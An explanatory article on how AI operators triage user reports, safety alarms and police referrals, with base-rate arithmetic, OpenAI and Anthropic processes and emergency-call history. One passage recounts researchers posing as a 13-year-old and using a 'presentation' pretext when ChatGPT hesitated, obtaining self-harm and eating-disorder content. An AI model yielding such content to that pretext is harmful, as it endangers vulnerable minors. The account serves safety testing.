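# How AI systems with millions of users can handle user alarms, abuse reports and halt requests

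## Why most alarms are false when a system has millions of users

People sometimes need to tell the company running an AI system that something has gone wrong, or to stop the system. A parent may find that a chatbot has been giving a teenager dangerous advice, or an office worker may see an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, send emails nobody asked for. Adding a button for these reports is easier than handling the messages that come in. More than a billion people a week use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. If one in a thousand of them pressed such a button each week, OpenAI would receive more than a million messages a week. Some would concern lives in danger, but most would not, and someone would have to review the messages to tell which were which.

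### Reports, halt requests and escalation

A *report* is a message in which a person tells an operator (whoever runs the system) that something harmful has happened or is about to happen. It can be a tap on a flag icon, a written complaint or a lawyer's notice. A *halt request* is a person's demand that an AI system stop what it is doing. People can make this demand only for themselves, as when a user stops an agent halfway through a purchase, or for others too, as when a father asks a company to switch off a chatbot character that thousands of children talk to.

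*Escalation* means passing a case to someone with more authority, such as a specialist reviewer, a trusted contact or the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its software and then its trained reviewers find signs of danger. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations that contain threats against other people and may refer an imminent threat to the police. When OpenAI wrote that post, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

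In both of these examples, software flagged a conversation, which makes the signal *system-detected*. A signal is *user-triggered* when a person deliberately raises an alarm. The difference matters for the arithmetic below because people who file reports have usually noticed something, so real problems should make up a larger share of reports than of conversations picked at random. Scanning software has to check every conversation, including ordinary ones about recipes or homework.

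A *genuine report* concerns a real problem that the channel exists to catch. Every other report is a *false report*, and people send false reports for three quite different reasons:

- **Accidental:** a user scrolling on a crowded train brushes the flag icon with a thumb.
- **Mistaken:** a user misreads milligrams as grams and reports a correct answer about painkillers as lethal advice.
- **Malicious:** a student reports a classmate's account for threats the classmate never made, hoping to get the account banned.

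Calling an alarm false doesn't mean the user did anything wrong. The user who misread the dose did what the company would want by raising the alarm, and a remedy that suits the spiteful student may scare that user out of ever reporting again.

### From the base rate to precision

No company can read everything, so operators put a filter in front of their reviewers, which might be software, a questionnaire or a junior member of staff. The filter's *sensitivity* is the share of genuine reports it passes on, and its *specificity* is the share of false reports it sets aside. Reviewers care about its *precision*, which is the share of the reports reaching them that are genuine.

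Precision depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also on the *base rate*, the share of all incoming reports that are genuine. To find it, take the genuine reports that get through and divide them by everything that gets through, genuine and false together:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

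Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 reports a week, of which 2,000 are genuine, a base rate of 0.2%. Its filter, which most people would call good, catches 90% of the genuine reports (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Genuine | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on to reviewers | 1,800 | 49,900 | 51,700 |
| Set aside | 200 | 948,100 | 948,300 |
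| All reports | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 51,700 reports that reach a reviewer, 1,800 are genuine, so precision is 3.5%. Reviewers see about 28 false reports for each genuine one, which over time makes them slower and less attentive (alarm fatigue). At six minutes each, the reports take 5,170 hours to read, or one forty-hour week for about 129 people. Another 200 genuine reports never reach a reviewer.

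The filter still helps, because without it, reading every report would take 2,500 people, and one report in 500 would be genuine instead of one in 29. But genuine reports are so rare that most of those it flags are still false. Statisticians calculate this with a rule that *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) uses to explain medical tests: posterior odds (after the test) equal prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the test flags a genuine case than a false one. Here it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The prior odds are 1 to 499, and multiplying by 18 gives odds of about 1 to 28. The test in the paper's medical example is far better, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but the disease is so rare that a citizen who tests positive is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill.

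People often get this wrong. Psychologists call the error *base-rate neglect*, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) measured it among students on an introductory machine-learning course, after earlier researchers had found it in medical students and staff. The classic question concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test flags about 50 healthy ones and one sick one, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of disease. People who hear "5%" tend to think a positive result is fairly conclusive. Counting people instead of using percentages helps them avoid this error, which is why the running example uses whole reports.

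Raising the filter's specificity would improve precision far more than raising its sensitivity. Increasing sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 3.5% to 3.9%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would cut the false reports reaching reviewers from 49,900 to 9,980 and lift precision to 15%. At 99.9% specificity, reviewers would see 998 false reports and precision would reach 64%. Specificity matters more because, when genuine cases are rare, nearly all of the reviewers' work comes from the small fraction of false cases that pass the filter. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* likewise recommends a much lower false-positive rate for rare diseases. However, a stricter filter usually loses genuine reports as well, and the specificity calculations here assume that sensitivity stays at 90%.

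With this filter, most alarms are false only if fewer than about 5.3% of incoming reports are genuine, and an operator can check that share. A small, specialised channel, such as one that only hospitals can use, could easily exceed it. An open button in front of a billion people probably does not, although the 0.2% used here is an invented figure, not a measurement.

A laboratory test can hide this problem. On a test batch that is half genuine and half false, the filter's precision is 95%, but on the live stream it is 3.5%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that precision changes with the mix of cases, while ROC summaries (which set sensitivity against the share of false cases let through) do not. A company can therefore honestly report an excellent test result and still overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

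The same work describes a harder problem, in software that looks for market reactions to announcements. The same rule produces both the true and the false detections, so the false ones share the features of the true ones. Filters for user reports probably behave similarly. A filter that looks for talk of killing will pass on complaints about a video game along with real threats, and the false reports that reach a reviewer will be the ones that most resemble genuine reports.

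### When a report is likely enough to act on

A precision of 3.5% sounds like a reason to ignore the pile. Whether it is one depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Call the probability that a report is genuine *p*, the cost of responding to a false report *C_false*, and the cost of failing to respond to a genuine one *C_miss*. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × *C_false* on average, because the response is wasted only if the report is false. Doing nothing costs *p* × *C_miss* on average. Acting is the better choice when the first amount is smaller, and rearranging gives the threshold:

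$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, so one should act on whatever is more likely true. When one mistake is worse, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) describes a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

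If a user reports that a chatbot gave a rude answer, the company might adjust the system for everyone. An unneeded adjustment can make the chatbot timid and bland for millions of people, while one uncorrected rude answer does little harm. If an unneeded adjustment is five times as bad as a missed problem, the threshold for acting is a 5/6 (83%) probability that the adjustment is needed. If a user reports that someone is about to kill himself, the company might send a short message asking a friend to check on him. If missing a genuine case is a thousand times as bad as sending an unneeded message, the threshold is 1/1,001, about 0.1%.

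In the running example, a report that passes the filter has a 3.5% chance of being genuine. If the reports are threats to life, that is above the 0.1% threshold, so every one deserves a response. If they are complaints about rudeness, it is below the 83% threshold, so none does until more evidence comes in. An operator that used 83% for everything would ignore all 1,800 genuine threats, and one that used 0.1% for everything would readjust its chatbot over 49,900 groundless complaints. With a single threshold of 10%, the operator would still ignore every threat, and it would also act on rudeness complaints with only a 10% chance of being genuine.

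So the threshold has to vary with the harm at stake. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows for this by using a separate threshold for each record when the consequences of an error differ from case to case. The threshold should also vary with the response. Reading a report takes six minutes, while sending police to a stranger's door can have far more serious consequences, so a report that easily justifies a reading may come nowhere near justifying a police visit. Reading all 948,300 reports that the filter set aside would take 94,830 hours and turn up 200 genuine ones, or 474 hours for each. That would be absurd for rude answers. For threats to life, it would be about twelve weeks of one person's work per endangered person found, and it is not obvious that a company should refuse to do that work.

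The rule is hard to apply in practice for two reasons. First, as *To do or not to do* (2021) explains, the threshold works only with *calibrated* estimates, meaning that about 3% of the cases marked 3% turn out to be genuine. Many filters produce scores that rank reports without estimating how likely each one is to be genuine. Second, the operator has to weigh the expense of a review against the harm of missing a genuine report, which is partly a moral judgement. The company pays for the reviewer's time, but the person in danger suffers if the report is missed, so an operator that counts only its own expenses will set the threshold too high.

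Wrongly treating a good Wikipedia edit as vandalism seemed worse than missing a bad one, but it was unclear how much worse. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* tried values from 1 to 50 times as bad. Above 30, the best threshold on the test data was 1, which meant the software would never have acted, because it wasn't reliable enough to justify risking such a serious mistake.

### How large the real numbers are

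The best-known public figures on people in danger come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the newsletter Platformer calculated that this meant 1.2 million people a week in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

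These figures measure *prevalence*, how common something is among users, and not the number of reports. Their closeness to the invented 0.2% above is a coincidence. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has not necessarily told the company anything, and may not want to. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who wrote to ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts in the months before her death in February 2025. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know. A report button helps only if somebody uses it, and in a case like hers the people who would have used it didn't know there was anything to report.

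More recent totals use the same 2025 percentage. In August 2026, NPR applied it to 900 million weekly users and got 1.35 million people. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which would make the total 1.8 million, but that figure is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the user count can include people with several accounts or devices more than once. OpenAI also warned that its percentages might change materially as its methods and users changed.

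OpenAI's post explains in a footnote that the company has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, and that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The rate in OpenAI's case is higher, at 15 users in 10,000, but the company has hundreds of millions of users. If the filter from the running example scanned all 800 million users of October 2025, it would correctly flag 1.08 million people and wrongly flag about 40 million, for a precision of 2.6%. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take over 100,000 full-time staff. With 99.9% specificity, the false flags would drop to about 800,000, but the reviews would still take some 4,700 people. OpenAI does not publish how accurate its real detectors are, so these figures show only the size of the task. Pulitzer Center's *Inside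 the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to go through.

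## What AI companies do with reports and warnings today

OpenAI learns of problems from people, who press a report button or send the company a notice, and from its own software, which scans conversations for signs of danger. It has published a fairly detailed account of what it does after the software flags something, but only a few sentences about what happens to a user's report.

### How a case moves through OpenAI

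A user can flag an answer inside ChatGPT or fill in a web form, and someone who has never used ChatGPT can also send a notice. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, to review these messages as quickly as possible and to tell the sender, "as appropriate", whether it took action.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles cases that its own systems detect. Classifiers (software that sorts text into categories) and other AI models look for signs of harm in what people write, and hash-matching compares uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. When the software flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, decide that the user has broken the rules, or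 escalate it. A limited number of cases get an in-depth investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

OpenAI does not explain in either document whether a user's report of a threat joins the same queue. If a student tells OpenAI that a classmate has been planning an attack with ChatGPT's help, an investigator may see the message within the hour, or it may wait behind complaints about rude answers.

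At the end of the process OpenAI can do several things, and they differ a good deal in who finds out:

| Action | What prompts it | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A possible breach of the rules | The user |
| Ban | A serious breach, such as planning violence | The user, and sometimes a parent |
| Notice to a parent | Signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account | The parent |
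| Notice to a trusted contact | Signs of a serious self-harm risk in an adult who has enrolled | The user, then the contact |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to other people | The police |

A mistaken warning only briefly annoys the user, so it makes sense to automate warnings. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes a system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings automatically, while people typically reviewed violations that could lead to the loss of an account. On 30 October 2026, the company announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation by itself when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that it may temporarily pause an account after several such endings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A novelist who loses a chat about a murder scene can start another one,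 but a paused account is a bigger nuisance, and OpenAI has not given any figure for how often its software misjudges these conversations.

OpenAI now tells parents more than it used to. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and then its reviewers find signs of acute distress. These alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, according to notes of an April 2026 session with the company (Better Internet for Kids, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for violating its rules on violence.

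### When the complaint is about ChatGPT itself

Most of OpenAI's published penalties apply to users. *Transparency & content moderation* lists account restrictions, warnings, limits on sharing, the blocking of search results, and the removal of forum posts and customised chatbots from public view. None of these changes what ChatGPT tells people, so the list includes no obvious response to a parent who reports that the chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice. OpenAI may well pass such reports to the people who train its models, but it doesn't promise the sender that it will.

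In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form for reporting harmful responses. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how CCDH researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. They then reported each of the 20 most harmful responses through the form, including fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets. Over the next two weeks they received one reply. It came after seven days and did not identify the report it answered.

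This is a small test, with all 20 reports sent from one account on one day, and a sensible triage system might group them and answer once. Silence doesn't prove that nobody read them, because the company could have acted on a report without writing back. But the sender can't tell whether that happened. A real 13-year-old who reported something frightening and heard nothing for a week would have little reason to report again, so silence would suppress reports even without any deterrent.

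### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI has explained one of its procedures in enough detail to follow from beginning to end. Trusted Contact, which it began rolling out on 7 May 2026, is the feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to notify in a crisis. OpenAI describes the sequence as follows:

1. The user picks one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept, and nothing is active until they do.
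2. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin the conversation.
3. A small, specially trained team reviews the situation. OpenAI says it strives to do this in under one hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app notification. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, with a link to expert advice on how to do that. It contains no transcript.

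Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

The user gets the warning before human reviewers look at the case, so a false alarm that the reviewers dismiss reaches the user but not the contact. Someone who quoted a song lyric, for example, sees an unnecessary warning, but no friend gets a worrying text. The warning also gives a person in danger the chance to speak first, though someone determined to hide a plan could use that time to remove the contact.

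Advance consent also makes a false alarm less harmful, since both people have agreed to the message, and the message reveals very little. Under the threshold rule, OpenAI can therefore justify sending it on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police. However, the feature protects only people who switched it on and had somebody to name.

Trusted Contact starts when the system detects a problem, and the announcement mentions no way for the contact to start the process. A brother who has agreed to be his sister's trusted contact may notice on the phone that she sounds strange. He may know more than the software does, but he has no dedicated way to report his concern.

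### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia. OpenAI wrote in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that the case then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time.

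About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities about conversations that described gun violence and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) summarises.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to a local secondary school, where she shot dead five children and a teacher before killing herself, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. Families of the victims later sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

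In late April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". On 28 April the company published the account of its review process described above, which Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge. On 2 May the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to report violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

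OpenAI's April 2026 text sets a looser test than the one its reviewers applied in June 2025. The reviewers looked for credible and imminent *planning*, while the new test is an imminent and credible *risk*. OpenAI adds that its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, the means or the timing in a conversation. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" such cases to the police, and in April 2026 it wrote that it notifies them.

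Whether OpenAI was wrong not to report the account depends on how many other accounts looked the same in June 2025, a number it has not published. Suppose its reviewers had banned 1,000 people for similar conversations and one of them went on to kill. By the threshold rule, reporting all 1,000 would be right only if missing the killer is at least 999 times as bad as one needless referral. Eight people died, and many readers will think missing the killer was easily that bad. Others will point out that armed officers would have visited 999 people who weren't going to hurt anyone, and that some of those visits could have gone badly. If only 50 accounts looked like hers, there would be little argument for not reporting them.

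OpenAI also had poor options in June 2025. A ban enforces the rules but does nothing about the danger, and it may remove the company's best way of monitoring that danger, since the person stops writing where reviewers can see. OpenAI did not yet have parental controls or Trusted Contact, which still covers only self-harm. It had no option between closing an account and calling the police that might have informed a worried adult.

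### What more than 200 police referrals can show

OpenAI reported in its October 2026 post that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is about 15 a week, from a service with more than a billion weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, how many users or conversations they came from, or how the total compares with any earlier quarter.

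Without those figures, the count could come from a very good system or a very bad one. If there were 220 real plots in a quarter and 180 of OpenAI's 200 referrals each concerned a different one, precision would be 90% and sensitivity 82%. If there were 2,000 real plots and only 20 of the 200 referrals each concerned a different one, precision would be 10% and sensitivity 1%.

A rising count of referrals would also be weak evidence that more people are dangerous, because OpenAI loosened its criteria after Tumbler Ridge, and looser criteria produce more referrals on their own. A referral count for the second quarter of 2025 would at least show how large that change was.

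OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as support. One concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to Rijo, police arrested him after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police alleged that for two months he had used ChatGPT to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

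That complaint deserves attention whatever the facts of this case. A message that looks like a plan on its own can look like fiction, or like an answer to a leading question, when read with the other half of the conversation. An investigator who receives only one half has to verify the report with less evidence than OpenAI's reviewers had.

Fifty-four days before 13 August is about 20 June, so the arrest and the referral that led to it came before the third quarter began. The best-documented success that OpenAI offered alongside its figure therefore can't be one of the 200.

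OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. It has committed to including anonymised examples and "relevant data", but not any particular figures. The most useful figure would be the number of cases OpenAI investigated in depth and then decided not to refer.

### Anthropic's process

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, works in much the same way. Its Safeguards Team runs classifiers to detect violations, and the company can then warn a user or suspend or close the account. The classifiers are versions of Claude, each trained or instructed to detect one kind of violation, and several can monitor a conversation at once, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

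*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on the local station WINK News, describes a case in Bonita Springs, Florida, in which Anthropic's software flagged the conversations of a woman who had allegedly told Claude of a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read the conversations, the company judged the threat credible, and it informed the local police, who arrested her. She faces a charge of making a written threat, a second-degree felony in Florida.

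The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary. Reviewers of private conversations will often face this problem, because people write in diaries about doing things they don't intend to do. The charge is for the threat itself, so even a conviction would not show that she would have carried it out. An operator that counted every arrest as a correct report would therefore overstate the precision of its reporting. The case may also make other people warier of confiding in a chatbot.

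The two companies are nearly impossible to compare by numbers because they published different counts. In October, OpenAI gave a count of police referrals but not of bans. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but gives no total for police referrals on the same page. That is about 63,000 bans a day. Spending six minutes on each would have taken roughly 1,100 full-time employees the whole half-year, so software presumably made most of these decisions. The total also doesn't measure danger, because it includes people who broke the company's terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, along with those who tried to do harm.

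Both companies publish one comparable number, their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material. In the same six months OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI makes about 300 child-safety reports for each police referral of the kind it counted in October. Part of the reason is that US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse images when they learn of them, while, according to AI Law Wiki, chatbot companies have no clear duty to report planned violence.

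The evidence for illegal images also differs from the evidence for threats. Hash-matching against known illegal images produced 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports. A match is close to conclusive, so false positives are extremely rare and the company can send many reports without overwhelming the recipient with mistaken ones. No comparable matching method can identify a sincere threat.

### Counting the reports that people send

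The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers the best chance of learning how many user reports these companies get and how many turn out to be right. It requires online services to publish how many notices they receive about illegal content and what they did in response. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish spreadsheets for 2025 on a common template. The tables are easy to misread, and OpenAI explains several of the pitfalls in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

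OpenAI lists each notice under the category that the sender chose. If a user reports a post as violent and the reviewer decides that it is fraud, OpenAI acts on the fraud but leaves the notice in the violence row. If the reviewer finds no breach of the law or of OpenAI's terms, the company closes the notice without action. The share of notices that led to action is therefore a rough base rate for notices that identify real problems, but it is probably too low. For example, a user might report an answer about dieting that is harmful but lawful and permitted by the terms. That user has noticed a real problem, but OpenAI would close the notice without action.

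Response times need even more careful reading, because OpenAI calculates the median for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory holds. For example, if one subcategory has 900 notices with a median of 100 hours and two others have five notices each with a median of one hour, the published median for the whole category would be one hour, even though nearly all the notices are in the 100-hour group. A table entry of "0 hours" means anything up to half an hour.

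The counts of OpenAI's own-initiative actions are easy to misread too. The company may take two actions against one piece of content and record both, so the total can exceed the number of items. It also files warnings under suspension of the service, so the suspension total includes many people who received a message but were not locked out.

Anthropic's data cover a shorter period, May to December 2025, and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA. The company describes its approach as two pillars, its own detection and reports from users. Its summary of the data, however, mentions its detection systems and the blocking of search links but not user reports. Here too, the public learns more about what software detected than about what users reported.

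OpenAI is under growing pressure to provide better figures. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the DSA's strictest rules by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature alone. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental health (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under these rules. They don't apply to Claude, since Anthropic put Claude's EU audience for the six months to October 2025 well below the threshold.

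### Two US laws that let the public start the process

American law has added two user-triggered routes of its own, and they handle the problem of false reports in nearly opposite ways.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images, including those made with AI, that are published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a way to request removal. The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

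The Act applies to services that mainly provide a forum for what users post, and to sites that regularly publish such images. It covers a social network whose users share AI-made pictures, but probably not a chatbot that generates a picture for one user in private, at least until somebody posts the picture.

The signature and contact details take the sender a little effort to provide, which should discourage the laziest abuse. A platform is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but it risks a federal penalty if it leaves up an unlawful one. Its *C_false* in the threshold rule is therefore close to zero, so it should remove almost anything reported in the proper form. For most victims, the law should work this way, because an image can spread widely in the time a careful investigation takes. Critics worry that people will use the form to remove lawful pictures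 that embarrass them, which would harm whoever posted the pictures rather than the platform.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give both AI developers and members of the public a way to report a "critical safety incident". A report includes the date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. Developers must file within 15 days of discovering an incident, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

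Few incidents meet the definition. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that coaches one teenager towards suicide does not meet the definition, and Tumbler Ridge appears not to either.

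Few members of the public could witness an event like that, so a large share of their reports will probably be false under the law's definition, even when they are sincere and the harm is serious. The legislature seems to have expected this. The Office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. The state agency therefore doesn't have to read everything, and members of the public have no assurance that anyone will read their reports.

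## The report button and form

The procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic begin once a signal has reached the company. A user's report reaches it only if the user finds the button, presses it on purpose and gives a reviewer enough information to act on. AI companies have published little about how often reports fail at these steps. Emergency telephone services have faced the same problem for decades and have counted their accidental calls, so their records are a good guide to designing the first screen.

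### Finding the button in a crisis

People rarely read a platform's rules before they need them. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who flag posts on social media. Some had learned about flagging by watching friends do it, two had heard about it at school, and only one had learned about it from a platform's policies. Another participant praised Reddit for putting its report button where a new user would look.

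A chatbot's report button should be next to the answer that caused the trouble. But a user in distress may type "I want to report this" into the chat instead. If the chatbot replies sympathetically but the company receives nothing, the user may wrongly believe that she has raised the alarm. Typing those words should therefore open the report form. People without an account, such as a teacher who has seen a pupil's screenshots, also need a public page for making reports.

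### Calls that nobody meant to make

A button that is easy to find is also easy to press by accident. In the early 2000s many American mobile phones came with 911 stored as a shortcut, so a bump on the 9 or 1 key in a handbag could dial the emergency number. Some older phones dialled numbers at random when their batteries ran low, and eventually reached 911. *Misuse and Abuse of 911* (Sampson, 2004), a guide for police, reports that these phantom calls made up 25% to 70% of 911 calls in some communities. The California Highway Patrol estimated that 1.8 to 3.6 million of the 6 million mobile calls it received each year were phantom.

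In 1999, the US telecoms regulator asked manufacturers to redesign their phones to prevent accidental 911 calls, and most apparently ignored the request, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Misuse and Abuse of 911*. The manufacturers had little reason to hurry, because the police paid for the calls. An AI company both designs the report button and pays the people who read the reports. That gives it a good reason to prevent accidental presses, but also tempts it to make the button hard to find.

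The problem returned with smartphones. Between October 2022 and February 2023, an Android update added a shortcut that calls the emergency services when someone presses the power button five or more times, according to Police Professional's *Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls*. Some US call centres reported increases of up to 30% in May and June and attributed most of them to the shortcut, according to *Update on Android Emergency SOS Feature & Accidental 9-1-1 Calls* by NENA, the American association for emergency call centres. Dunya News' *UK Police warn Android phone users over emergency call feature* reports that Devon and Cornwall Police received 169 silent calls in 19 hours one Sunday. The force said such calls took 20 minutes each to deal with, which adds up to about 56 hours of work.

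Cuthbertson (2023) explains in *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls* that pressing the button for the Android shortcut starts a countdown during which the user can cancel the call. But a person whose phone is being squeezed in a pocket usually doesn't notice the countdown.

Skiers had the same trouble with Apple's crash detection, which automatically calls 911 after what looks like a severe car crash. The user has 20 seconds to dismiss the alert, according to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*. iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reported that the call centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 such calls in one weekend, none of them for a real emergency. Dispatchers rang back, but skiers with phones deep in their pockets often didn't answer. Apple updated the software,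 but the county sheriff told KUNC (2023) that the numbers had not changed and his centre was getting as many as 20 calls a day. Apple told reporters that the feature had already helped to save several lives, according to MacRumors (2023).

Cars also make accidental emergency calls. Car and van models approved for sale in the UK since April 2018 must have eCall, which dials 999 after a serious crash or when someone presses a button, often labelled "SOS". Two thirds of these calls are false alarms, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). In Norway the share was 92%, according to Seglsten's *De aller fleste Ecall-alarmer er falske* (2026). Those totals include automatic calls, so they don't show how often people press the button by mistake. But Finnish officials, quoted by the transport agency Traficom, have had to remind drivers not to test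 the system. People will press an unfamiliar button to find out what it does. To allow for this, a report button can open a page that explains what will happen, and send nothing until the user presses again.

Designers also need to know why people press the report button before they choose a remedy. In a case described by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, San Diego police investigated 911 hang-ups from 20 pay phones near the Mexican border in 1994. Unlicensed taxi drivers were calling to draw officers away, late-night revellers were playing pranks, and travellers were dialling 911 instead of 011, the international code. An officer painted the 9 keys red to help the travellers. Calls from the phones fell by half, but the owners had also removed ten of the 20 phones, which could explain the whole drop.

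### Pressing 55

British emergency operators have a simple way to check whether a silent call is genuine. A person who dials 999 reaches an operator at the telephone company BT, who asks which service they need. If the caller can't speak but coughs or taps the handset, the operator passes the call to the police. If the operator hears nothing suspicious and the call comes from a mobile, the call goes to an automated system called the Silent Solution. The caller hears a 20-second recorded instruction to press 55 for the police, while the operator stays on the line and listens, according to Abertay University's *Police Silent Solution*. If the caller presses nothing, the call ends.

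Pressing 55 during a silent 999 call connects the caller to a police call handler, who can ask yes-or-no questions and then decides what to do, so it doesn't guarantee that officers will come (Full Fact, *Facebook post on how to make a silent 999 call is misleading*, 2020).

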